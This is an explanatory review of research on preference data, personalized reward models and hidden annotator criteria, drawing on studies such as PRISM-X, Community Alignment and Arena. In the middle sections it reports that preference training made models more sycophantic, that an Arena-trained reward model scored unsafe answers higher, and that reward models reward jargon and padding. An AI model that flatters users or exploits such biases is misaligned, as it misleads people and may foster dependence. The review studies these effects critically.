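| PRISM | Chat preferences | 1,400 | about 6 |

On the four large datasets, past ratings contained the most usable information. Profiles of only a few lines retained more than 70% of it. Demographics usually added little, except on OpinionQA, where they beat profiles because political affiliation predicts political opinions. In ValuePrism, the researchers treated each value, right or duty as a separate annotator, so only three of the four large datasets provide evidence about people.

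None of those three contains preference comparisons, and part of what the models learned would not help predict them. On DICES, sorting annotators into two groups preserved 60% of the usable information, and the groups differed mainly in how sensitive they were to toxicity. As in the emoji study, such differences in strictness would cancel out in a preference comparison.

PRISM is the only one of the six datasets with chat preferences, and there the benefit was small and uncertain. This is weak evidence on whether stable tastes exist, because each person made about six choices and a profile was often based on only two to four of them. Sorensen and colleagues also compared each person's favourite response with the runner-up, which is usually the closest comparison available and probably the noisiest.

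Other evidence suggests that demographics are a poor substitute for a person's past choices. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh et al., 2025), Llama 3.3 70B predicted users' choices in PRISM correctly 54.4% of the time with no information about the user, 53.9% with demographics, and 57.8% with examples of the user's past choices.

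Demographic groups differ on average. In Community Alignment, the weight on prose versus lists varied significantly with age, gender and education, and the weight on sustainability varied significantly with politics and country. But these tests compare a model with one weight for everyone to a model with one weight per group, and neither model allows for differences between individuals. A few prolific annotators with strong tastes could therefore make their whole group look different.

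### Reward models with personal weights

Most personalized reward models rest on the idea that people judge responses by the same few components but weight them differently:

$$r_h(x, y) = w_{h,1}\,\phi_1(x, y) + \dots + w_{h,d}\,\phi_d(x, y)$$

The components φ are a neural network's scores for response *y* to prompt *x*, and *w<sub>h</sub>* holds the weights of user *h*. This is an attribute model, except that the network learns the attributes from choices and each person has their own weights. After training the components on many people's choices, developers can keep them fixed and fit a new user's weights by logistic regression.

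The components needn't correspond to criteria that people use. Doubling a component and halving everyone's weight on it leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does mixing the components and adjusting the weights to match. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, penalize large weights to keep training stable, but many equivalent sets of components remain.

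*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) includes a theoretical analysis of when such models help. A model that can tell people apart can be more accurate than any pooled model if people disagree, but if everyone has the same taste, it has no advantage and may need more data to reach the same accuracy. The paper also derives an upper bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on the whole population. Recruiting more annotators can shrink this bound to zero, but collecting more choices from the same annotators can't. For a fixed budget, the bound is smallest with one choice from each of as many people as possible. But that design is bad for studying individual taste, because one choice per person can't reveal anyone's weights.

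The paper's experiments use simulated people who like or dislike each of 13 features, such as length or the number of adverbs. Shenfeld and colleagues also rely mostly on simulation. In one of their datasets, language models played 84 users, each with two fixed traits, such as preferring short answers. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, their personalized model's AUC was 10–15% higher than a standard reward model's. For PRISM, they added choices made by language models because no two participants had judged the same pair. Results like these show that the method can detect tastes when they are present, but they do not show that real people have such tastes.

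### Gains with real users

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested their method on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons, which the method used to estimate their weights, and then 15 more between an ordinary GPT-4o answer and a version adapted to those weights. The adapted version won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. The study didn't compare the adapted answers with answers adapted to average preferences or to another volunteer's, so it's unclear how much of this advantage came from individual taste. If most of the volunteers liked more detailed answers, for example, one adjustment for everybody might have worked as well.

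The benchmark that Ryan and colleagues built allows a fairer comparison. It contains choices by 131 Arena users and 723 PRISM users, with a median of 7 comparisons per Arena user and 22 per PRISM user. They had a language model write a persona for each user from that person's earlier choices. They then trained reward models with and without personas:

| Size of reward model | Arena, no persona | Arena, with persona | PRISM, no persona | PRISM, with persona |
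|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 69.0% | 69.0% | 61.7% | 61.5% |
| 8 billion parameters | 68.3% | 67.3% | 64.3% | 63.1% |
| 70 billion parameters | 71.5% | 72.2% | 63.5% | 64.0% |

The personas made no measurable difference. The margins of error are about ±5 points for Arena and ±2 for PRISM, so a benefit of a point or two could easily go undetected. Only 18% of the Arena training examples included a persona, so the models also had little training in using them on that dataset.

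Three existing methods for personalizing reward models did worse than the ordinary model, scoring 54% to 61%. But the ordinary model had learned from much more data, because it could also use choices from people whose histories were too short for personalization. The result is therefore stronger evidence that pooling data helps than that annotators don't differ in taste.

The choice of test pairs may also have hidden some of the benefit. Ryan and colleagues kept pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed, hoping to select matters of opinion. But judges may also disagree when two responses are about equally good, and people's own choices are probably least consistent on such pairs.

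Personal information did help a language model not trained on these datasets. On Arena, showing Llama 3.3 70B a user's past choices raised its accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0%, with a gain of about 0.8 points per extra comparison up to 15. The improvement may reflect the user's own taste, or the examples may have taught the model what Arena users like in general. A reward model trained on everyone's choices reached 71.5% without any information about the user. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have had to show the model another user's choices.

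The researchers did check the content of the personas in this way. PRISM participants had written down what they wanted from a chatbot, and the researchers used GPT-4o mini to judge whether a persona matched such a statement. Personas written by the largest model matched the right person's statement in 56% of cases and a random person's in about 46%. The personas evidently contained some personal information, but also much that would fit anybody.

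Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test with real people in *PRISM-X*. Two years after PRISM, they invited its participants back, and 530 people from 52 countries compared four language models without knowing which was which. The first model had learned from everyone's PRISM choices. The second had also learned a short set of numbers for each participant, which steered its responses. The third was the original Llama model with instructions describing the user, and the fourth was the same model without them.

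| Model | Chosen as the best first response | Rating after the conversation, compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from everyone's choices and the participant's own | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Learned from everyone's choices | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Original model with a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

About three quarters of the improvement in ratings came from preferences that participants shared. The personalized model scored 1.5 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale, a statistically significant but tiny difference. In a direct comparison for best first response, the personalized model would win about 53% of the time, a borderline significant advantage.

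The pooled model may already have served some individual tastes. Kirk and colleagues point out that prompts reveal something about the person, so a model trained on many people's choices can learn that those who ask in a certain way like a certain kind of answer. Participants had also given their original preferences two years earlier, in about five conversations each. But nobody in the experiment saw a model adapted to a different participant, so even the 1.5 points might not come entirely from individual taste.

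Describing the user to the model made things worse, mostly because it led to shorter answers. This experiment used small open models, and such descriptions may work better with stronger ones.

### Consistency within and between people

Comparing how well people agree with themselves and how well they agree with others would measure individual taste without relying on a particular personalization method. This requires *R* and *A* for the same preference comparisons, and recent studies come close to providing both but don't.

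Participants in PRISM-X ranked and rated the four models. In 68.8% of cases, they gave their highest rating to the model they ranked first. The rankings and ratings had a correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.57, which, ignoring ties, means that they put about 79% of pairs of models in the same order. But participants did both in one sitting and probably remembered their first answers, so this isn't a retest. They also wrote their own prompts, so nobody else judged the same conversations. The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has the same limitation. Qiu and colleagues measured how well annotators agreed with themselves and with each other, but for ratings of similarity.

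People's descriptions of their own preferences seem more stable than their choices. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants the descriptions they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that their description still applied. However, it is easy to agree with one's own words, and 47% edited theirs when given the chance.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that trained annotators agreed only moderately about how well responses suited a particular user, and that reward models' scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.3. The paper argues that ideally the user should judge the responses. Otherwise the ratings mix the user's taste with other people's guesses about it.

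### Little taste or too little data?

Small gains from personalization could mean that people have few stable tastes, or that researchers have too few choices per person to learn them. The spreads in Community Alignment make it possible to estimate how much the lack of data matters.

By the formula above, learning half of the differences between people on prose versus lists takes about 23 comparisons per person. It takes about 83 for a feature with a spread of 0.22 and about 625 for one with a spread of 0.08. The median Arena user in the benchmark by Ryan and colleagues supplied seven comparisons.

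Knowing each annotator's exact weights on the five most divisive features would raise the explained share by at most about nine percentage points. With seven comparisons per person, even an ideal method would gain only about one and a half of those points. If a study with so few comparisons per person finds almost no benefit, it could be missing most of the effect.

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how individual patterns emerge from many judgments. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained their answers. A classifier identified the annotator 57% of the time from a single answer (chance was 25%) and 96% of the time from the average of 50. But it could also use writing style, such as the length of the explanations, to recognize people. Identifying someone from 50 answers is also much easier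 than predicting that person's next choice, which still contains all the occasion noise.

Other evidence also suggests that tastes are modest. Methods that work within ten answers on simulated people have helped real people much less, so real tastes must be weaker, less consistent or more varied than the simulated ones. The figure of nine points is probably too high, because two of the five features concern prose and must overlap, and some of the differences may come from people's choice of topics. Even nine points would be only about a tenth of what the extracted features leave unexplained in Community Alignment.

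The lack of data is therefore a good explanation for the small gains, but it doesn't imply that annotators have large, undiscovered differences in taste. For the features measured so far, annotators do differ, mainly on a few matters of style, and these differences account for a small part of the residual. Differences in taste on unmeasured features could add to this. More comparisons per person would help most if researchers chose them well. Movva and colleagues found that with only a few conversations, the model learned more from those whose responses differed most in format than from random ones.

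### Which stable tastes to serve

A stable taste isn't necessarily one a developer should serve, because an annotator may consistently prefer flattery, or prefer toxic answers to refusals.

Developers have the strongest reason to serve stable tastes when those tastes affect only the user. If 18% of people prefer paragraphs, giving them lists benefits nobody. Many users also want personalization. Among the returning PRISM participants, the share who mentioned personalized guidance in their written preferences rose from 42% to 50% in two years. A developer who overrides such preferences has to claim to know what is good for users better than they do.

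Sorensen and colleagues add an argument about fairness. People don't choose the country they grow up in, but they can, to some extent, choose their values, so it may be more respectful to represent them by values they endorse than by their demographic group. People can also read a written profile and correct what the system has inferred about them, which they can't do with a list of numbers.

The case against is that people can prefer responses with traits that harm them. In PRISM-X, an AI grader scored responses for sycophancy on a ten-point scale. With length and three other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher. Training on participants' choices made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend. Kirk and colleagues worry that months of use could lead to emotional dependence, which wouldn't show up in ratings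 given after a few minutes. Their experiment didn't measure long-term effects.

Pooled training can cause these harms too, since a model learns to flatter if most people reward flattery. Personalization adds the risk of distorting answers in whatever way each person likes, such as by always confirming their political views. It also requires information that people may not want to share. PRISM-X participants gave methods based on their explicit judgments an average acceptability rating of 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological traits.

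Movva and colleagues propose a compromise in which developers personalize only features they consider low-risk, such as formatting, and leave political or value-laden ones alone. An attribute model makes this practical because one feature can have a personal weight while the others stay fixed, which is much harder with a black-box reward model. But someone still has to decide which features are low-risk, and a user might reasonably object to a developer who personalizes bullet points but imposes one view of how cautious an answer should be.

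Describing a user's taste to them and asking whether they endorse it would help with cases like flattery, which many people reward but might not ask for. It wouldn't settle every case, because a user may fully endorse a preference for abusive content about other people. The objection then concerns those people, whose interests the user's choices don't reflect.

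## Criteria that shape choices without being named

Comparing annotators reveals the tastes that divide them. A criterion that influences nearly everyone in the same way doesn't show up in these comparisons, so researchers have to look for it in the cases where most annotators choose differently from what the attribute model predicts.

### Signs of a missing criterion

One sign that unnamed criteria shape choices is that a black-box reward model predicts new choices better than the attribute model does. Researchers can make this comparison with one label per pair, but it doesn't identify the missing pattern, which may be a quirk of the dataset.

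Having a second annotator judge the same pair gives more direct evidence. An annotator's residual on a pair is the choice, coded as 1 or 0, minus the predicted probability. If the attribute model gives the structured answer about sleep a 62% chance, an annotator who picks it has a residual of 0.38, and one who picks the short answer has a residual of −0.62. The product of two annotators' residuals is 0.14 if both pick the structured answer, 0.38 if both pick the short one and −0.24 if they split. If 62% is the right probability and the two choose independently, these products average zero. An average above zero over many pairs means annotators depart from the model in the same direction, and four times that average is the share for unnamed shared criteria in the earlier formula. Researchers can then read the pairs where several annotators made the same choice against the model and look for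 what those pairs have in common.

Once researchers have a guess about an unnamed criterion, they can score it as a new attribute and refit the regression. If its weight is clearly different from zero when the old attributes are held fixed, and predictions for new pairs improve, the new attribute adds information. It may still only be correlated with the criterion that actually affects choices. The test can also miss a real criterion that affects choices by changing how people judge an attribute already on the list, as confident wording seems to do.

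### Mistakes in confident prose

Hosking and colleagues, whose regression of quality ratings on ten error types was described earlier, also ran an experiment on tone. Five language models wrote 1,500 summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. Some requests had an added instruction to write cautiously, assertively, in simple words or in complex language, but annotators saw only the original request and the text. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each text was.

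A change of tone might also change how many errors a text really contains. The researchers therefore checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and used their own labels as an expert estimate. These are the rates of factual errors, leaving out responses that refused the request:

| Hidden instruction | Errors according to crowdworkers | Errors according to experts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
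| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5 |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16 |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22 |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20 |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 14 |

Crowdworkers marked factual errors three times as often in cautious texts as in assertive ones, while experts marked more errors in the assertive texts. The crowdworkers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but many probably didn't when a text sounded confident.

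The sizes of the gaps are uncertain. The 300 expert checks covered five conditions, with at most about 60 texts in each, so the 17-point difference between the cautious and assertive gaps has a margin of error of about ±15 points. The experts also knew what the experiment was about. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so the remaining cautious texts may have answered easier requests. They also tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong.

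Overall quality correlated at 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Hosking and colleagues note that the influence could run either way, since readers may call a text assertive because they find it good. The hidden instructions give slight evidence that assertiveness affects quality ratings, because texts written to sound cautious got the lowest ratings and those written to sound assertive scored slightly above texts written without any instruction. But an instruction to sound unsure changes more than tone, as the refusals show. As with the HelpSteer2 ratings, these correlations can't be converted into a share of choices explained.

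People may choose an assertive response because they like its tone or because they miss its mistakes. If they miss the mistakes, the effect of adding assertiveness to an attribute model depends on who scored truthfulness. Crowdworkers rate assertive texts as more truthful than they are, so the weight on truthfulness already includes some of the effect of assertiveness, and adding assertiveness separately might change very little. With expert scores for truthfulness, assertiveness would get its own weight.

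### A preference for predictable text

Some criteria are hard to put into words at all. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators favour typical text, meaning text that reads as familiar and predictable. They draw on psychological findings that people like things they have met before and tend to judge easily processed statements as truer. Their measure of typicality comes from a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Leaving out a noise term, their formula for the reward of a response amounts to

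$$\text{reward} = u + \alpha \log p$$

Here *u* is the real usefulness of the response, *p* is the probability the base model assigns to the response given the prompt, and α is the weight on typicality. If α is above zero, the more predictable of two equally useful responses gets the higher reward.

To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer in which both responses had the same correctness rating. They used the difference in average log-probability per token (a word or part of one) to predict which response was rated more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response one standard deviation more predictable than the other would be rated more helpful about 59% of the time. By the approximation used earlier for personal weights, this effect explains only 3–4% of the variance.

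They also used all 28,283 pairs, with the difference in correctness as a second predictor. α fell slightly, to between 0.46 and 0.49. But an extra standard deviation of predictability now multiplied the odds of winning by 1.8 instead of 1.4, because the pairs differed about twice as much in predictability.

The regression shows that likelihood predicts helpfulness when correctness ratings are equal, but it is less clear whether typicality is the criterion. HelpSteer also has ratings for coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the reported regressions hold none of them fixed. Coherence could explain the result, since a garbled sentence is both incoherent and improbable. Length could too, because the opening of a text is the hardest part to predict and makes up a smaller share of a longer text, so longer texts tend to have a higher average likelihood per token. Adding the other ratings and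 the word count to the regression would be an easy check.

Zhang and colleagues also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets and scored them with five smaller base models. The preferred response was the more probable one 54% to 62% of the time. They take this as evidence about human annotators, but GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets and another mixes human and AI labels. This check also did not control for correctness.

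Their larger claim is that typicality bias makes trained models repetitive, for example by telling the same joke about cars every time. Training with reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. With the reward above, a fully optimized model gives each response a probability *q* that follows

$$q \propto p^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{u/\beta}$$

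With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent of *p* is 6.7. If the base model is twice as likely to tell one joke as another equally good one, the trained model is about 100 times as likely. But the formula multiplies α by the log-probability of the whole response, while the regression used the average log-probability per token. For responses of 200 tokens, the matching weight is 0.57/200, or about 0.003, which makes the exponent 1.03 and leaves the odds close to two to one. For a joke of 20 tokens, the exponent would be about 1.3. The measured bias may contribute to repetitive output, but it is too weak to explain much of it in this way.

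A later test on language models gives little support to the idea that preference training teaches models to prefer predictable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through training. Each version wrote short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories from the other family, with length held fixed. Measured with a base model from the other family, the trained versions' stories were 7–9% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 24–25% less for Zephyr. Nearly all of this drop came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. No trained model's preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point when judging, but with only ten story prompts, the study can't rule out growth of up to about five points on the pairs that differed most. The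 result provides little direct evidence about people, especially because open models often learn from AI-generated preferences.

The predictability of a text can still affect how language models judge it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examined why they favour text by models from their own family. When the text's likelihood under the judge was added to the regression, the weight on family fell from 0.299 to 0.116. More than half of the apparent family preference was therefore associated with predictability, which the original weight alone did not show.

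### Refusals on Arena

The strongest feature that Movva and colleagues found on Arena is described as "refuses user's request". At equal length, it lowers the predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. In most pairs with high values of this feature, one response properly refuses a toxic request and the other complies, often with unsafe content. None of the principles that Inverse Constitutional AI extracted from the same dataset concerned unsafe responses, so even a method designed to find criteria can miss one with a large effect.

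The description doesn't fit the feature exactly. The feature is active in 16% of pairs, but a language model found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%. Responses that avoid sexual content also do worse, by 14 points, and this effect didn't change when the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal.

They then tested how these choices affect a reward model by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature. A reward model trained on the original Arena data had learned to score unsafe answers higher. It got 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2 right, where guessing would get 25%. Training on the swapped data raised this to 46.2%, and accuracy on other subjects, such as mathematics, stayed within the margin of error.

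However, swapping the labels both removes 1,000 training examples that favour unsafe answers and adds 1,000 that oppose them, so some of the improvement may come from the added examples. Deleting the pairs instead would show how much harm the original choices did. The same swap also changes Arena's ranking. Of 30 AI systems, 16 moved by at least 50 rating points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

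We can't tell from either result why Arena's visitors vote this way. They write their own prompts, so someone whose request is refused has an obvious reason to pick the other answer. Some may specifically want toxic content, while others may be testing what the systems will do. A developer would reject the votes in either case, but only someone who wants toxic content would also prefer the toxic response when neither response is a refusal.

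### The same feature, liked and disliked

On other datasets, annotators prefer refusals. In HH-RLHF, engaging with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing lowers the win rate by 14 points. To compare datasets on equal terms, Movva and colleagues had GPT-5 mini judge 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets on the same list of described features. Several features changed sign:

| Feature | Raises the win rate | Lowers the win rate |
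|---|---|---|
| Flippant joke instead of advice | Reddit, Arena | HH-RLHF |
| Informal, expressive tone | Arena | PRISM |
| Critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |

Other features had more consistent effects. People generally preferred direct, specific answers and structured formatting.

These reversals could occur even if the annotators have the same values. Reddit users asking for funny stories and crowdworkers asking for practical help could agree about when a joke is welcome. Preferences also depend on the competing response, since a joke that beats a dull answer may lose to a useful one. To find out whether the people or the situations differ, researchers would have to give the same pairs to both groups.

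The cause makes little difference to prediction. In an attribute model fitted to a mixture of these datasets, the opposing effects of jokes partly cancel out, as those of refusals did in the earlier example. A black-box model can often identify which dataset a pair comes from, using the prompt and the style of the responses, and apply that dataset's preference. Its advantage on such a mixture can therefore come from weighting a listed attribute differently for each dataset, without any new criterion.

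Preferences can also reverse within one dataset. In PRISM, responses that assert definitive opinions lose 8 points, but those that decline to express any opinion on a controversial topic lose 14. Responses with a neutral tone gain 9. Annotators seem to want a response that engages with the question without taking sides. A single attribute for how opinionated a response is would not capture this, because annotators dislike both ends of the scale.

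### What the dislike of sustainability means

In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowers the predicted win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues doubt that this means the annotators are hostile to environmental concerns, since 75% of them describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, and the losing responses often bring up the environment when nobody asked about it. For instance, a beginner who wanted help building a website got advice to choose a host that runs on renewable energy.

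The statistical problem is that relevance is missing from the regression, so listed attributes that correlate with it absorb part of its effect. In a linear regression,

$$\text{estimated weight} = \text{true weight} + (\text{weight of the omitted attribute}) \times b$$

where *b* is the average change in the omitted attribute when the listed one goes up by 1. Suppose people don't care at all about sustainability, but each point of relevance on a five-point scale is worth a reward of 0.7. If responses that mention sustainability are on average two points less relevant, the estimated weight is 0 + 0.7 × (−2) = −1.4. A response with that handicap wins 20% of the time against an equal rival, which is a loss of 30 points from a criterion that nobody applied.

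The dataset's design makes this likely. The four answers to each prompt reflect different values, so one of them could easily emphasize the environment, whatever the question.

Irrelevance doesn't explain every example. One prompt asked what was driving the growth of remote work. The chosen answer pointed to wellbeing and work-life balance, and the rejected one to environmental concerns. Both answers are on topic, but annotators may have found the second less plausible as a cause. The weight on sustainability also varied with annotators' politics, which suggests that attitudes play some part.

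Movva and colleagues reached their interpretation by reading examples. A stronger test would separate prompts about the environment from the rest. If irrelevance is the reason, mentioning sustainability should not make a response less preferred when the user asked about it. Until someone runs this test, we can't rule out that a reward model trained on these choices would penalize the subject everywhere, including in answers about climate policy.

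### Whether annotators can name their criteria

Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, and WIMHF never used these explanations. For 5,000 pairs, GPT-5 judged whether an explanation mentioned any of the four features most active in that pair. It found a match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random features that were inactive in the pair. If each of the four features matches independently, these rates correspond to roughly 21% for one active feature and 10% for one inactive feature.

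The difference is good evidence that the features capture things people notice. For example, one annotator picked a response about a bike tour because the list format made the route easier to follow, and the top feature for that pair was the use of lists.

Beating the inactive-feature baseline is weak evidence that the features decided the choices. The two responses barely differ on an inactive feature, so annotators had little reason to mention it, and almost any real difference between the texts would have beaten that baseline. GPT-5 was also instructed to ignore direction, so an explanation that praised the discussion of AI would match the feature "does not discuss AI". An annotator's explanation could therefore match a feature even if their preference was the opposite of the one the regression found.

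The 39.6% without a match are just as hard to interpret. Some of those annotators may have used a criterion that WIMHF missed, but explanations are often too vague to match anything, and the feature descriptions are imperfect.

Even a clear explanation may be wrong. Movva and colleagues cite Nisbett and Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people often can't report accurately on their own reasoning. In the assertiveness experiment, for example, someone who misses an error because the text sounds confident can't give that as a reason, and would probably write that the response was accurate.

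Asking annotators for their reasons can also change the criteria they use. Hosking and colleagues collected quality ratings from workers who had just checked the texts for errors and from workers who rated only quality. The first group's ratings tracked nearly every type of error more closely. Requiring annotators to give reasons may therefore produce choices that fit those reasons better than ordinary choices would.

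Explanations would be more useful if researchers tested them against the annotator's other choices. An annotator who says lists are easier to follow should choose lists more often than other people do, even when no explanation is requested. Some annotators in Community Alignment made hundreds of choices, so researchers could run this test on at least some of them.

### Changing one property at a time

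The most direct way to find out whether a property matters is to change it and leave everything else alone. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with reward models. Given two responses that a reward model has scored, a language model proposes a reason for the higher score, such as "breaks the process into ordered steps". Another language model adds this property to the lower-scored response and removes it from the higher-scored one. If the proposed reason is right, adding the property should raise the score and removing it should lower it.

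Editing responses in both directions guards against side effects of rewriting. If the rewriting model polishes every response it edits, scores will rise after both edits, and the proposed reason will fail the second test, which requires the score to fall.

On the reward model FsfairX, 35.6% of the reasons that GPT-4o proposed passed both tests. About 25% would pass by luck if every edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score. He and colleagues then trained smaller models on the results of such tests, and the best reached 48.4%. So reasons that sound convincing are often wrong even for a reward model, which researchers can query as many times as they like.

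The method also found six properties that seemed to raise another reward model's scores without improving the substance of a response. One was assertive wording, such as changing "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You should expect around 70% accuracy". This resembles what Hosking and colleagues found in people, but a reward model doesn't necessarily score responses on the same basis as its annotators. For example, if annotators choose thorough answers and thorough answers are usually long, a reward model may learn to reward length. Adding empty sentences to an answer will then raise its score, even though the annotators would have disliked them.

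Showing the edited texts to people as well can reveal this. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each property, a language model rewrote 100 responses to increase it, then rewrote the results to remove it. Comparing the two rewritten versions cancels most side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

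Across the five properties, having more of a property correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. Models and people picked different responses in 39.4% of cases. Some of this disagreement arises because a majority of three people is an unreliable measure of what most people prefer. If 70% of the population prefers one response in every pair, the majority of three random people will favour the other one 22% of the time, so even a model that always picked the response most people prefer would disagree with them that often.

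The results varied widely by property. In natural pairs from the reward models' training data, responses with a list beat those without one 65.5% of the time. The models' preferences conflicted with people's on only about 15% of the edited pairs for list formatting, so people apparently like lists for their own sake, at least on questions like these. Responses with jargon won 54.4% of the natural pairs, but the models' preferences conflicted with people's on more than half of the edited pairs for jargon. Jargon's small advantage in the natural pairs probably came from other qualities of the responses that contained it, and the models rewarded the jargon instead.

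Other comparisons also show stronger preferences in models than in people. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people chose the formatted response in 57% of their judgments on 30 pairs, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Four of five language-model judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did, and the fifth chose it about as often.

Edits can also mislead. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the wordier version of a sentence about exercise changes "improves cardiovascular health" to "enhanced cardiovascular system functionality". A reader who rejects it may object to the jargon or the clumsiness rather than the length. People always judge a particular rewrite, so a result is convincing only if several kinds of rewrite produce it.

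### When a black-box advantage is an artefact

A reward model can also beat an attribute model because of how researchers collected or divided the data. Every annotator in Community Alignment picked one response out of four, so the same winning text can appear in three pairs. If these pairs are divided between the training and test data, a large network may recognize the text, which a regression on 32 features can hardly do. Keeping all pairs from one prompt on the same side of the split prevents this.

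Individual annotators can cause a similar problem. An annotator who made hundreds of choices may keep returning to the same topics, and a network could learn, for example, that questions about Italian travel go with a dislike of lists. Part of its advantage would then come from individual taste, which researchers would mistake for a shared criterion. Testing on annotators absent from the training data removes this part of the advantage.

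A reward model may also learn to recognize which language model wrote a response. PRISM's responses come from 21 language models, each with its own typical phrasing. If one of them usually gives better answers, the phrases common in its responses predict the winner even though no annotator cares about them. This can't happen in Community Alignment, where a single model wrote every response, so the reward model's clear lead there must come from something else. On Reddit, upvotes may depend on how early a comment appeared as well as on its content, and early comments may have a recognizable style.

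New judgments can help distinguish these artefacts from criteria that people share. Researchers could show several hundred pairs that the two models rank differently to new annotators who write none of the prompts. If the new annotators agree with the black-box model's ranking 60% of the time on 500 pairs, with a margin of error of about ±4 points, its predictions probably reflect something that readers respond to, or at least something correlated with it. Editing the responses can then help identify what that is. If the new annotators split evenly, the model's advantage may come from an artefact or from a preference that only the original annotators had. Showing the same pairs to some of the original annotators would help determine which.
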